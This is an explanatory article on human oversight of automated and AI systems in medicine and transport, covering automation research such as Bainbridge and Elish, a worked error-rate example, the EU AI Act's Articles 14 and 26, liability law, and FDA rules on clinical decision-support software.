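# Human oversight of AI in medicine and transport: who decides and who is responsible

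## Dividing decisions and responsibility between people and machines

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person monitors the system in use and can correct, overrule or stop it. The overseer may be a doctor who checks a diagnosis suggested by software, a pilot who watches an autopilot, a driver in a car that steers itself, or an employee in a distant office who responds to queries from a driverless taxi. Lawmakers and companies often present such oversight as the safeguard that makes automation acceptable where a mistake can injure or kill. The question of whether people can do this job is older than artificial intelligence (AI). Psychologists and engineers have studied it since the mid-twentieth century, mostly in aircraft and industrial plants.

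Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe three things oversight might achieve, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. In what they call synergy, person and machine together do better than either would alone. They also warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. That warning is hard to apply without knowing which kind of responsibility is meant.

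### Three meanings of "responsible"

One of their examples is software that examines head scans for bleeding. The software highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of a bleed, and a radiologist then reads the scan and writes the report. The radiologist is responsible for the scan in the everyday sense of having the task.

Decision authority is the right to make the choice that takes effect when a person and a machine disagree. For example, if software flags a bleed and the radiologist sees none, the hospital's rules should determine which finding goes to the surgeon.

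Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for an outcome to a regulator, a court, an employer or the public. Liability is the narrower legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. A hospital may have to compensate a patient for a mistake by a radiologist it employs, and a manufacturer may have to explain its software to a regulator even though nobody at the company saw the patient.

Some rules give one person both the authority to decide and the responsibility. For decades, a US federal regulation has made the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), a study of automation accidents, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish quotes this regulation and observes that control of the aircraft has since spread to software and its designers, while responsibility has stayed with the pilot.

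Other arrangements give the task of oversight to people who lack the authority to intervene. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes this case and also the problem of operators who have full formal authority but don't use it. They may fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right, or feel unqualified to challenge it.

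### How engineers divide the work

The best-known attempt to divide tasks between people and machines dates from 1951, when American officials were planning a new air traffic control system. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951) compared people with the machines of the day. They judged that people were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long experience, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. They considered machines better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

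The obvious way to use the Fitts list, as engineers came to call it, is to give each function to whichever side does it better. Some entries have aged badly. Software now recognises patterns in medical images, and the psychologists who compiled the list had cautioned that they could not foresee what later machines would do. The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods raise a deeper objection to the method itself. They reject the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths that a designer can simply interchange, and argue that handing a function to a computer changes the remaining work and creates new human weaknesses, often unexpected ones. In reply, *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends the list as a rough theory of what designers actually do, which is to automate a function once a machine outperforms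 a person at it. Both views can be right, because the list may well predict what engineers will automate while offering little help with the work left to people.

Fitts and colleagues wrote that people are generally poor monitors, who grow bored and inattentive when little happens. They proposed that machines should monitor people instead, for instance through equipment that would stop an air traffic controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace. They offered this partly as a hypothesis for others to test, and the chairman of the committee behind the report expected some readers to dispute it. But a text from HFES, the American professional society for human factors research, calls the idea a cornerstone of modern system design. Human oversight of AI usually does the reverse and has people monitor machines.

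Half a century after the list, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided tasks more finely, into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting), and pointed out that designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The head-scan software automates much of the analysis, while the radiologist decides what to report and a surgeon acts. The scheme shows a weakness in many promises of human control. If a busy department leaves time to look only at the regions that the software highlights, a radiologist may make every decision and still know little about the scan beyond what the software supplied.

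For the deciding stage, the paper gives a ten-level scale, which the American research organisation MITRE reproduces. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 4 it suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person. If the overseer is distracted, overloaded or asleep, nothing takes effect at level 5, but the machine's choice goes ahead at level 6.

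Policy documents usually describe that difference in terms of a loop. A human is *in the loop* if a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. A human is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, illustrate both with examples from clinical trials. A researcher who confirms each participant selected by software is in the loop. A specialist is on the loop when software processes reports of minor side effects and passes on only the cases it cannot handle. Writers use the terms differently. *Beyond Levels of Automation*, for example, uses "in the loop" only for people who directly control the system, so a claim that a product has a human in the loop is unclear unless it specifies what the human does.

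Road vehicles have their own automation scale, which SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued in 2014. The current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | Name | Who drives and who watches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The person drives; the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency |
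| 1 | Driver assistance | The car steers or controls its speed; the person does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The car steers and controls its speed; the person watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The car drives within set conditions; the person need not watch but must take over on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | The car drives within set conditions and reaches a safe stop without a person's help |
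| 5 | Full driving automation | The car drives wherever a person could |

The most important division for oversight is between Levels 2 and 3. According to the trade publication The Robot Report, the standard treats everything up to Level 2 as driver support and everything from Level 3 up as an automated driving system. In ordinary usage, "driver assistance" covers both Levels 1 and 2. A Level 2 car may steer and brake for an hour without correction, but the person in the driver's seat is still the driver throughout. The levels describe only the driving task, and legislators and courts decide who pays after a crash.

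Scales of this kind describe a design well but are less good at predicting how people will use it. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with a colleague that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often do not match what happens in real workplaces.

### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic account of why the work left to human operators is so hard. She wrote that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must watch the system and take over if it fails, but automation has removed the easy parts of the work, which gave operators practice.

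Bainbridge drew mainly on chemical and power plants to explain why people who monitor an automated process may struggle to take it over. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who takes over after months of watching may overcorrect, and then cannot tell whether an odd reading shows a fault in the plant or a clumsy adjustment. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, and people acquire it only by controlling the process and seeing the results. The first generation of monitors could rely on what they had learned as manual operators, but their successors lacked that experience. Operators also need a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Somebody who has to step in within seconds has no time to do this. A failure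 that calls for a takeover is also likely to be unusual, and so to demand more skill than normal running does.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Laboratory studies of vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Bainbridge's most serious objection concerns computers that are used because they make better decisions than the operator. The operator cannot check the computer's calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task", because if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve it.

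Her remedies were practical, and several cost money. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Automatic systems should fail obviously instead of masking a fault until it is beyond control. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to the procedures and training that engineers use to make people more predictable, and argues that few of these measures would work without the human adaptability they are meant to suppress.

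The half-hour limit applies best to people on the loop, such as pilots on a long flight or drivers on a motorway. Automation bias is the more relevant hazard for a doctor who approves recommendations one by one rather than passively monitoring a system. This is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Experimenters have found it in experienced doctors. Where it is strong, a human in the loop adds little. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such cases and gives the example of police in Durham, England, who from 2017 used software to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but in practice frequently followed the software.

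### When review reduces errors

Overseers can fail by letting an error through or by overturning a correct output. An invented example shows how these two failures trade off.

Suppose an AI errs in a share *e* of cases. The overseer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *w* of its correct outputs. After review, the share of cases that end in error is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*

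where the first term counts the errors that slip past the overseer and the second counts the errors that the overseer introduces. Review reduces errors only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes, that is, if *e* × *c* exceeds (1 − *e*) × *w*. Let the overseer catch half of the AI's errors (*c* = 0.5) and wrongly overturn 3% of its correct outputs (*w* = 0.03), and compare two AIs over 1,000 cases.

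| | AI wrong in 150 cases | AI wrong in 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the overseer misses | 75 | 25 |
| Errors the overseer introduces | 25.5 | 28.5 |
| Errors after review | about 100 | about 54 |

The same overseer removes a third of the weaker AI's errors but slightly increases the better AI's. Rearranging the condition shows that review helps only when *e* is greater than *w* / (*c* + *w*), which here is about 57 errors per 1,000 cases. If the overseer overturned 2% of correct outputs instead of 3%, this break-even point would fall, and the better AI would end with 44 errors, fewer than without review.

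The sum rests on two assumptions that are doubtful in practice. The first is that all errors are equally harmful. If the errors the overseer catches would have done twice as much harm, on average, as those the overseer introduces, the 25 catches in the right-hand column outweigh the 28.5 new errors. A hospital that considers a missed bleed far worse than an unnecessary second scan could reasonably keep the reviewer.

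The calculation also assumes that *c* and *w* stay the same as the AI improves. Bainbridge argues that people stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, which suggests that *c* will fall. With *c* at 0.2, review would reduce even the weaker AI's errors only from 150 to about 145, a small benefit for a reviewer's salary. But both shares could also improve. The EDPS recommends that systems show a confidence level for each output, and overseers who knew which cases were doubtful might catch more errors and wrongly change fewer correct results. Finding out which happens in a given clinic or control room requires measuring both the errors that overseers miss and the correct results they change.

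### Where the blame goes

The person nearest to a failure is the easiest to blame for it. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent. In Elish's comparison, the operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

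One of her main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot could not work without them, and control passed to two relatively junior pilots who had spent most of their hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. Pushing the nose down would have ended the stall, and the aircraft was high enough to do it. But the control sticks did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. At extreme angles the computer discarded the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so the warning came back each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

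French investigators listed the feedback from the aircraft's systems, the crew's training and the crew's responses among the causes. American news reports led with the pilots, and typically mentioned further down that Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish adds that, under the American certification rules she cites, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If an accident grows out of the handover itself, the pilot is therefore the only component that can have malfunctioned.

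Elish concedes that the pilots had enough information to recover, but argues that the system had left them poorly placed to use it. A reader could accept both points and still hold the crew partly at fault. The concept is useful because it draws attention to the less visible decisions of the people who designed the controls, set the training and scheduled the repairs. It does not clear operators of blame, and it is not an argument against automation, which Elish notes has made flying much safer overall.

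Elish's evidence has limits too. It comes from a few well-known accidents and their coverage, mostly in the American press, and she examines public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses. Newspapers and plaintiffs blamed the software and its manufacturer, and the technicians escaped blame. Those accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already determined what was at fault. Elish expects crumple zones to form when an accident is sudden and highly publicised, and she saw one forming around the safety driver after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

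### Four questions for every case

Any system that divides work between a person and a machine can be put through the same four questions.

1. Who acts? The answer may differ between gathering information, analysing it, deciding and carrying the decision out.
2. Who may overrule, and what takes effect if that person does nothing?
3. Did that person have the information, time, skill and power to overrule in practice?
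4. Who answers afterwards, to whom, and who pays?

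## How the EU AI Act requires human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, creates legal duties that address parts of these four questions. It sorts AI systems by risk and applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery, CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples.

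The Act divides the duties between two organisations. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it. The *deployer* uses it. For the software that looks for bleeding in head scans, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the hospital. Article 14 sets out what the company must build, and Article 26 sets out what the hospital must do with it. Neither article applies yet because the EU postponed both in July 2026.

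### What the provider must build

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. It particularly covers risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, so it does not excuse a provider from meeting them.

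Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build them into the system where that is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The head-scan company might design the screen so that the radiologist sees the unmarked scan before the software's findings. It might instead instruct hospitals to have radiologists read some scans without the software, in which case the hospitals would do and pay for most of the oversight.

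Article 14 then lists five things that the system must enable an overseer to do. The right-hand column applies them to the head scans.

| Ability | What it could mean for the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knows that the software is weak on very small bleeds, and notices if it stops flagging anything |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remembers that a scan without a flag may still show a bleed |
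| Interpret the output correctly | Knows what a score of 80% means and how the company calculated it |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Can report "no bleed" against the software without asking permission |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Can switch the software off without losing track of unread scans |

The provider has to make these abilities possible "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 places no duty on the radiologist personally, and it does not generally require a human in the loop. A system that acts by itself while someone watches could comply if that person can oversee it effectively. The article also does not specify what happens when the overseer does nothing, which is the difference between levels 5 and 6 on the scale by Parasuraman and colleagues.

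The clause on automation bias is the weakest of the five, because awareness of a bias may not reduce it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A provider could arguably satisfy this clause with an on-screen warning that doesn't change anyone's decisions, but would find it harder to show that such a system was "effectively" overseen.

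### When two people must confirm a match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification software, which identifies people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The rule requires humans in the loop, so the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

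The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates. It also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of the technology, so this second exception could exempt many of the cases in which a false match does the most harm.

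How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two people judge the match "separately". If each reviewer would wrongly accept one false match in five and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one in 25. But their mistakes may not be independent, because both are looking at the same two faces, which may be alike, and both may have seen the software's score. If the second reviewer accepts whatever the first one accepted, the rate stays at one in five.

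### What the hospital must do

*Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Requiring authority addresses the weakness of Ofqual's advisory group, which had no authority. "Support" is vaguer. It could plausibly include enough time to read a scan properly, but the article sets no minimum time, maximum workload or staffing level, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

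The hospital must also monitor the software. If it has reason to think that the software may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The logs might help show how often radiologists disagreed with the software, but Article 26 does not require anyone to calculate this. The six-month minimum may end years before a patient brings a claim.

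Before introducing the software, the hospital must inform the affected staff and their representatives. Article 26 does not require it to inform the patient, because the article's duty to inform people affected by a system covers a different list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. But laws on medical consent may require the hospital to inform the patient.

Suppose the software misses a bleed because it performs badly on images from one model of scanner. If the company knew this and gave radiologists no way to find out, it has probably breached Article 14. If the instructions excluded that scanner and the hospital used it anyway, the hospital has breached Article 26. The hospital is also at fault if it gave the job to someone not trained to read the scan. But if a well-trained radiologist with enough time and a clear warning misread the scan, there may be no breach of either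 article, and the patient would have to rely on national negligence law. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches by providers and deployers, although each country decides how far it will fine public bodies. These fines would not apply to an employed radiologist, who is neither a provider nor a deployer.

A third provision, Article 4, covers staff knowledge of AI generally. It has applied since February 2025 to all providers and deployers, whatever the risk level of their AI systems. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. The European Union's July 2026 amendments replaced this with a duty to support the development of AI literacy, without having to guarantee any individual's level. The stated reason was the burden on smaller businesses. The amendments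 kept Article 26's stricter wording on competence and training, but until it takes effect, a hospital's only duty under the Act to prepare its radiologists is the weaker one in Article 4.

### Medical devices, power grids, cars and aircraft

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists uses that generally count as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure. Annex I lists product laws. The Commission explains in *High-risk AI in regulated products* that an AI system under one of these laws is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component, and the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body.

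| System | Do Articles 14 and 26 apply directly? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | Yes, but the Commission may limit Article 14 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | No; machinery law must reflect Article 14 | 2 August 2028 |
| Cars, aircraft and trains | No; future sector rules must take Article 14 into account | No single date |

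The body that assesses a medical device must also check that it meets the AI requirements, including Article 14. Providers of infrastructure software generally assess their own compliance. The Commission's draft examples in *Critical Infrastructure* classify AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but exclude a platform that analyses traffic flow without triggering any changes.

The examples for electricity are harder to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns, is high-risk. Software that detects anomalies for a human operator to check is not, because it only "enriches" the operator's decisions. Yet the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as summarised by the law firm Arthur Cox, state that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. The Commission also excludes from the high-risk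 category software that warns a control room of likely outages, partly on the ground that a false warning does not itself cause an outage. This reasoning does not account for an operator who has come to rely on the warnings and receives none, although the Commission does assume that other safeguards are in place.

Cars and aircraft fall under Section B of Annex I, a group of laws that, according to Pliauskaite's list, includes the main EU rules on vehicles, aviation and rail. Only a few provisions of the Act apply to Section B products, on matters such as classification and testing. This is true even of lane assistance, which the Commission gives as an example of a safety component because a car that steers unexpectedly can cause a crash. When EU institutions write detailed rules on AI safety components in these sectors, they must take Article 14 into account, but they have no matching obligation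 to carry over the duties in Article 26, which is in another part of the Act.

This omission may matter little in aviation, where other rules already govern pilots' licences, training and rest. The gap is wider for cars. Even if Article 26 applied to them, a private driver would not be a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Vehicle approval rules and national traffic law still determine who must watch the road and who is responsible if nobody does. The same is true in Britain, which has its own statute on automated vehicles.

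### What the 2026 regulation changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed when and where Articles 14 and 26 apply, but not their wording. High-risk systems listed in Annex III, often called stand-alone systems, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those covered by the product laws in Annex I must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and member states' slow progress in setting up supervisory authorities.

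Many existing systems have more time to comply. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. The exemption also covers deployers, so a private hospital could buy the head-scan software in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26, as long as the design dates from before August 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Frequent redesigns may bring much medical software under the Act sooner, but the rule also gives companies a reason to avoid significant improvements.

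The regulation moved machinery from Section A of Annex I, where the Act applies directly, to Section B. It left medical devices in Section A, although the Commission had proposed moving them too in a separate revision of medical device law in December 2025. However, a new clause allows the Commission to limit Article 14 and several other requirements for Section A products where product-specific law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027. The clause does not cover Article 26, so the hospital will still need competent overseers even if the Commission limits the company's design duties.

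### Ben Green's objection

These requirements assume that a suitably equipped person can oversee an AI system effectively. Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms and public policy, challenged that assumption while the Act was still a draft. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some emphasised officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green argued that the evidence supports none of these approaches. People often follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations of an algorithm's reasoning do not reliably help them tell the difference. Doctors who review software recommendations also miss errors.

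Green's larger complaint is that such policies let an agency justify adopting a flawed or controversial algorithm by pointing to the human reviewer as the safeguard. If the algorithm then causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the same reviewer for not stopping it. Elish's moral crumple zone describes much the same shift of blame, but Green argues that the law itself can help to create it.

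He proposes instead that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval. If studies showed that reviewers could not catch the algorithm's errors, the agency could not cite their presence as a reason to trust the algorithm.

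Green was writing about governments, and some of his proposal does not suit hospitals. It is unclear who would give democratic approval for head-scan software in a private clinic. Delay could also harm patients if the software would have found bleeds that radiologists miss on their own. But his demand for evidence is easier to meet in medicine than in many of the government decisions that concerned him, because later scans and the patient's condition often show whether there was a bleed.

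The best reply to Green's objection is that Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee a system *effectively*. If overseers cannot catch its errors, the provider has failed to comply, even if a reviewer is present. The Act also regulates accuracy, data and risk management separately, so a provider cannot lawfully neglect them and rely on a human to compensate. This answers part of the objection, but Article 14 gives no measure of effectiveness, so a regulator will struggle to reject a system whose overseer appears adequate in the documentation.

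Article 27 is the part of the Act closest to Green's proposal. It requires certain deployers, mainly public bodies, to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe how they will carry out human oversight, but they do not have to test that oversight or obtain public approval. The duty does not cover AI in medical devices or critical infrastructure.

### How to test whether oversight works

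Much now depends on technical standards, because a provider that follows a European standard recognised under the Act is presumed to meet the legal requirement the standard covers. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025), the bodies that write these standards, adopted exceptional measures to have them ready by the end of 2026. The draft on human oversight, part of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for public comment in Germany in August 2026, and the comment period closed only on 7 October. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* summary, it contains terminology, requirements and guidance for all sectors, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Such a standard could require providers to measure how well oversight works, but it is unlikely to set a limit on missed bleeds.

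The public has a limited view of this process. DIN, the German standards body, sells the draft for €105 or more. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission will also issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. Its draft guidelines on classification are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

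Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a useful test would separately measure handover, error detection and synergy, the three aims that Gaube and colleagues distinguish. A hospital could test error detection by slipping scans with known answers into radiologists' normal work and recording what they miss and what they wrongly change. Airports already do something similar by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays that baggage screeners examine.

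A small test would give only a rough estimate of how many errors radiologists catch. If they caught 20 of 40 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 35% and 65%. Narrowing that range to five points either way would take about 385 errors. Software that is wrong in 5% of cases would need some 7,700 ordinary scans to produce that many, so planting errors saves most of the time. Even so, a provider or a group of hospitals could run such a study much more easily than a single clinic. McClune (2026), in the commentary *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, argues that oversight should cost a little at first and save a great deal later. For testing, that depends on how many clinics can share the results.

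### Who pays for harm

Fines under the AI Act go to public authorities, so an injured patient has to claim compensation under other laws. The most important new one is the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), which expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and older products remain under the 1985 directive.

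Proving a defect in AI can still be difficult, but the directive makes it easier. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume one if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 14 applies, a patient might use a breach of it to trigger this presumption, for instance by showing that the head-scan software's limits were hidden from radiologists. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

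Another rule, relevant to the moral crumple zone, makes the manufacturer fully liable to the patient even if a third party's mistake and a defect together cause the injury. The head-scan company could not reduce the patient's compensation by arguing that the radiologist should have noticed the bleed, though national law may let it recover part of the money from the hospital. However, software that misses some bleeds is not necessarily defective. The test is whether it provides the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court might expect less of software sold for use with a radiologist. The directive also covers mainly injury, property damage and loss of data, so it does not help someone whom an algorithm unfairly refuses a loan.

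Claims that the hospital itself was careless depend on national law. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. Under certain conditions, courts could have presumed that a deployer's failure to follow the instructions or properly monitor a high-risk system led to the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A patient who can show that a hospital broke Article 26 must therefore still prove, under national law, that the breach caused the injury.

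### South Korea and Vietnam

Two Asian laws took effect while the EU was postponing its own rules. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses to provide human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy and transport. It is much less detailed than Article 14, its fines are capped at 30 million won (roughly €18,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing them. Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, with extra time for those already in use. It goes further than EU law on compensation. If a high-risk system causes harm even though the deployer followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim and can then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer if they have agreed to this. A Vietnamese patient would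 therefore have a claim against the hospital where a European patient might have to prove that the software was defective or the hospital was careless.

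## Doctors who review software recommendations in the United States

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check a program's recommendations can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the program. The FDA regulates medical devices, which can legally include software. A 2016 statute removed some software from that category, provided that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Companies generally need the FDA's permission to sell all but the lowest-risk devices, and must report serious injuries afterwards. Neither requirement applies to software outside the category, so the doctor's review largely replaces the regulator's. By contrast, under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

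### Four criteria for unregulated software

Decision-support software is not a device under the statute in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j* only if it meets all four of the statute's criteria.

1. **Inputs.** It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. **Information.** It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
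3. **Recommendations.** It supports or advises a health professional on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. **Independent review.** It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations, and its developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

The head-scan software does not meet the exemption's condition on inputs because it analyses images, however careful the radiologist is. Software that interprets heart tracings or genetic sequences also fails this condition. Software that advises patients directly fails the condition on recommendations. The exemption therefore mainly covers programs that use the text and numbers in a medical record to advise a professional.

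The review criterion requires that the developer intend the software to let doctors review its recommendations. It does not require evidence that doctors do review them, or that they catch errors when they do. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA guidance that explains the criteria, adds only that developers may need to run usability tests in some cases. Developers normally apply the criteria to their own products, and the guidance is not binding on them or the FDA.

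The statute lets the government regulate exempt software if it finds that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The government must first publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. It must also consider, among other factors, whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the software's advice.

### A mammogram follow-up program

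In one of the FDA's worked examples, a program analyses a woman's medical record after her annual mammogram, including the radiologist's written report, and gives the doctor a list of follow-up options. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and discloses a summary of its performance.

The program meets the requirement for inputs because it uses the radiologist's report and never analyses the mammogram itself. It also meets the requirements for information and recommendations, because it works from medical information and offers a doctor several options. The decision isn't urgent, and the doctor should have the time and training to assess the evidence.

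The program still fails the requirement that doctors be able to review its recommendations independently. The developer does not adequately disclose which items the program takes from the record or the report. Doctors cannot tell whether the developer kept the test cases separate from the training cases, or how breast density and ethnicity varied among the patients, so they cannot judge whether the results apply to their own patients. The program also does not show which variables most influenced a recommendation. The FDA therefore concludes that the program is a device.

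The developer could presumably fix all this by disclosing more, and the program would then escape regulation even though its algorithm and its mistakes stayed the same. Under the law, the doctor's better chance of catching those mistakes is reason enough for the FDA not to regulate the program. If the developer instead improved the program by letting it analyse the mammogram, it would become a device however well the developer explained it.

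### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance with a revised version, which it reissued on 29 January with a minor correction. The statute did not change. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) compare the 2022 and 2026 versions in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* and point out that the agency made the changes without asking for public comment.

| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
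|---|---|---|
| One recommendation instead of a list | A device | The FDA will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a disease | A device | The FDA will not enforce the rules for some scores, such as longer-term heart risk |
| Urgent decisions | A device, because the software fails on recommendations | Still a device, mainly because the doctor has no time for independent review |
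| Explanation owed to the doctor | A detailed account of the algorithm, data and testing | The same subjects, at a level of detail that suits the user, with the most relevant information first |

The change on single recommendations is the most important for oversight, because a doctor can more easily accept a single answer without considering alternatives. The FDA's examples include a program that usually offers several possible diagnoses but gives only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The program itself has to determine this in each case, and if it wrongly rules out the correct diagnosis, the doctor will not see it on the screen. The National Law Review noted that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will decide that only one option is appropriate.

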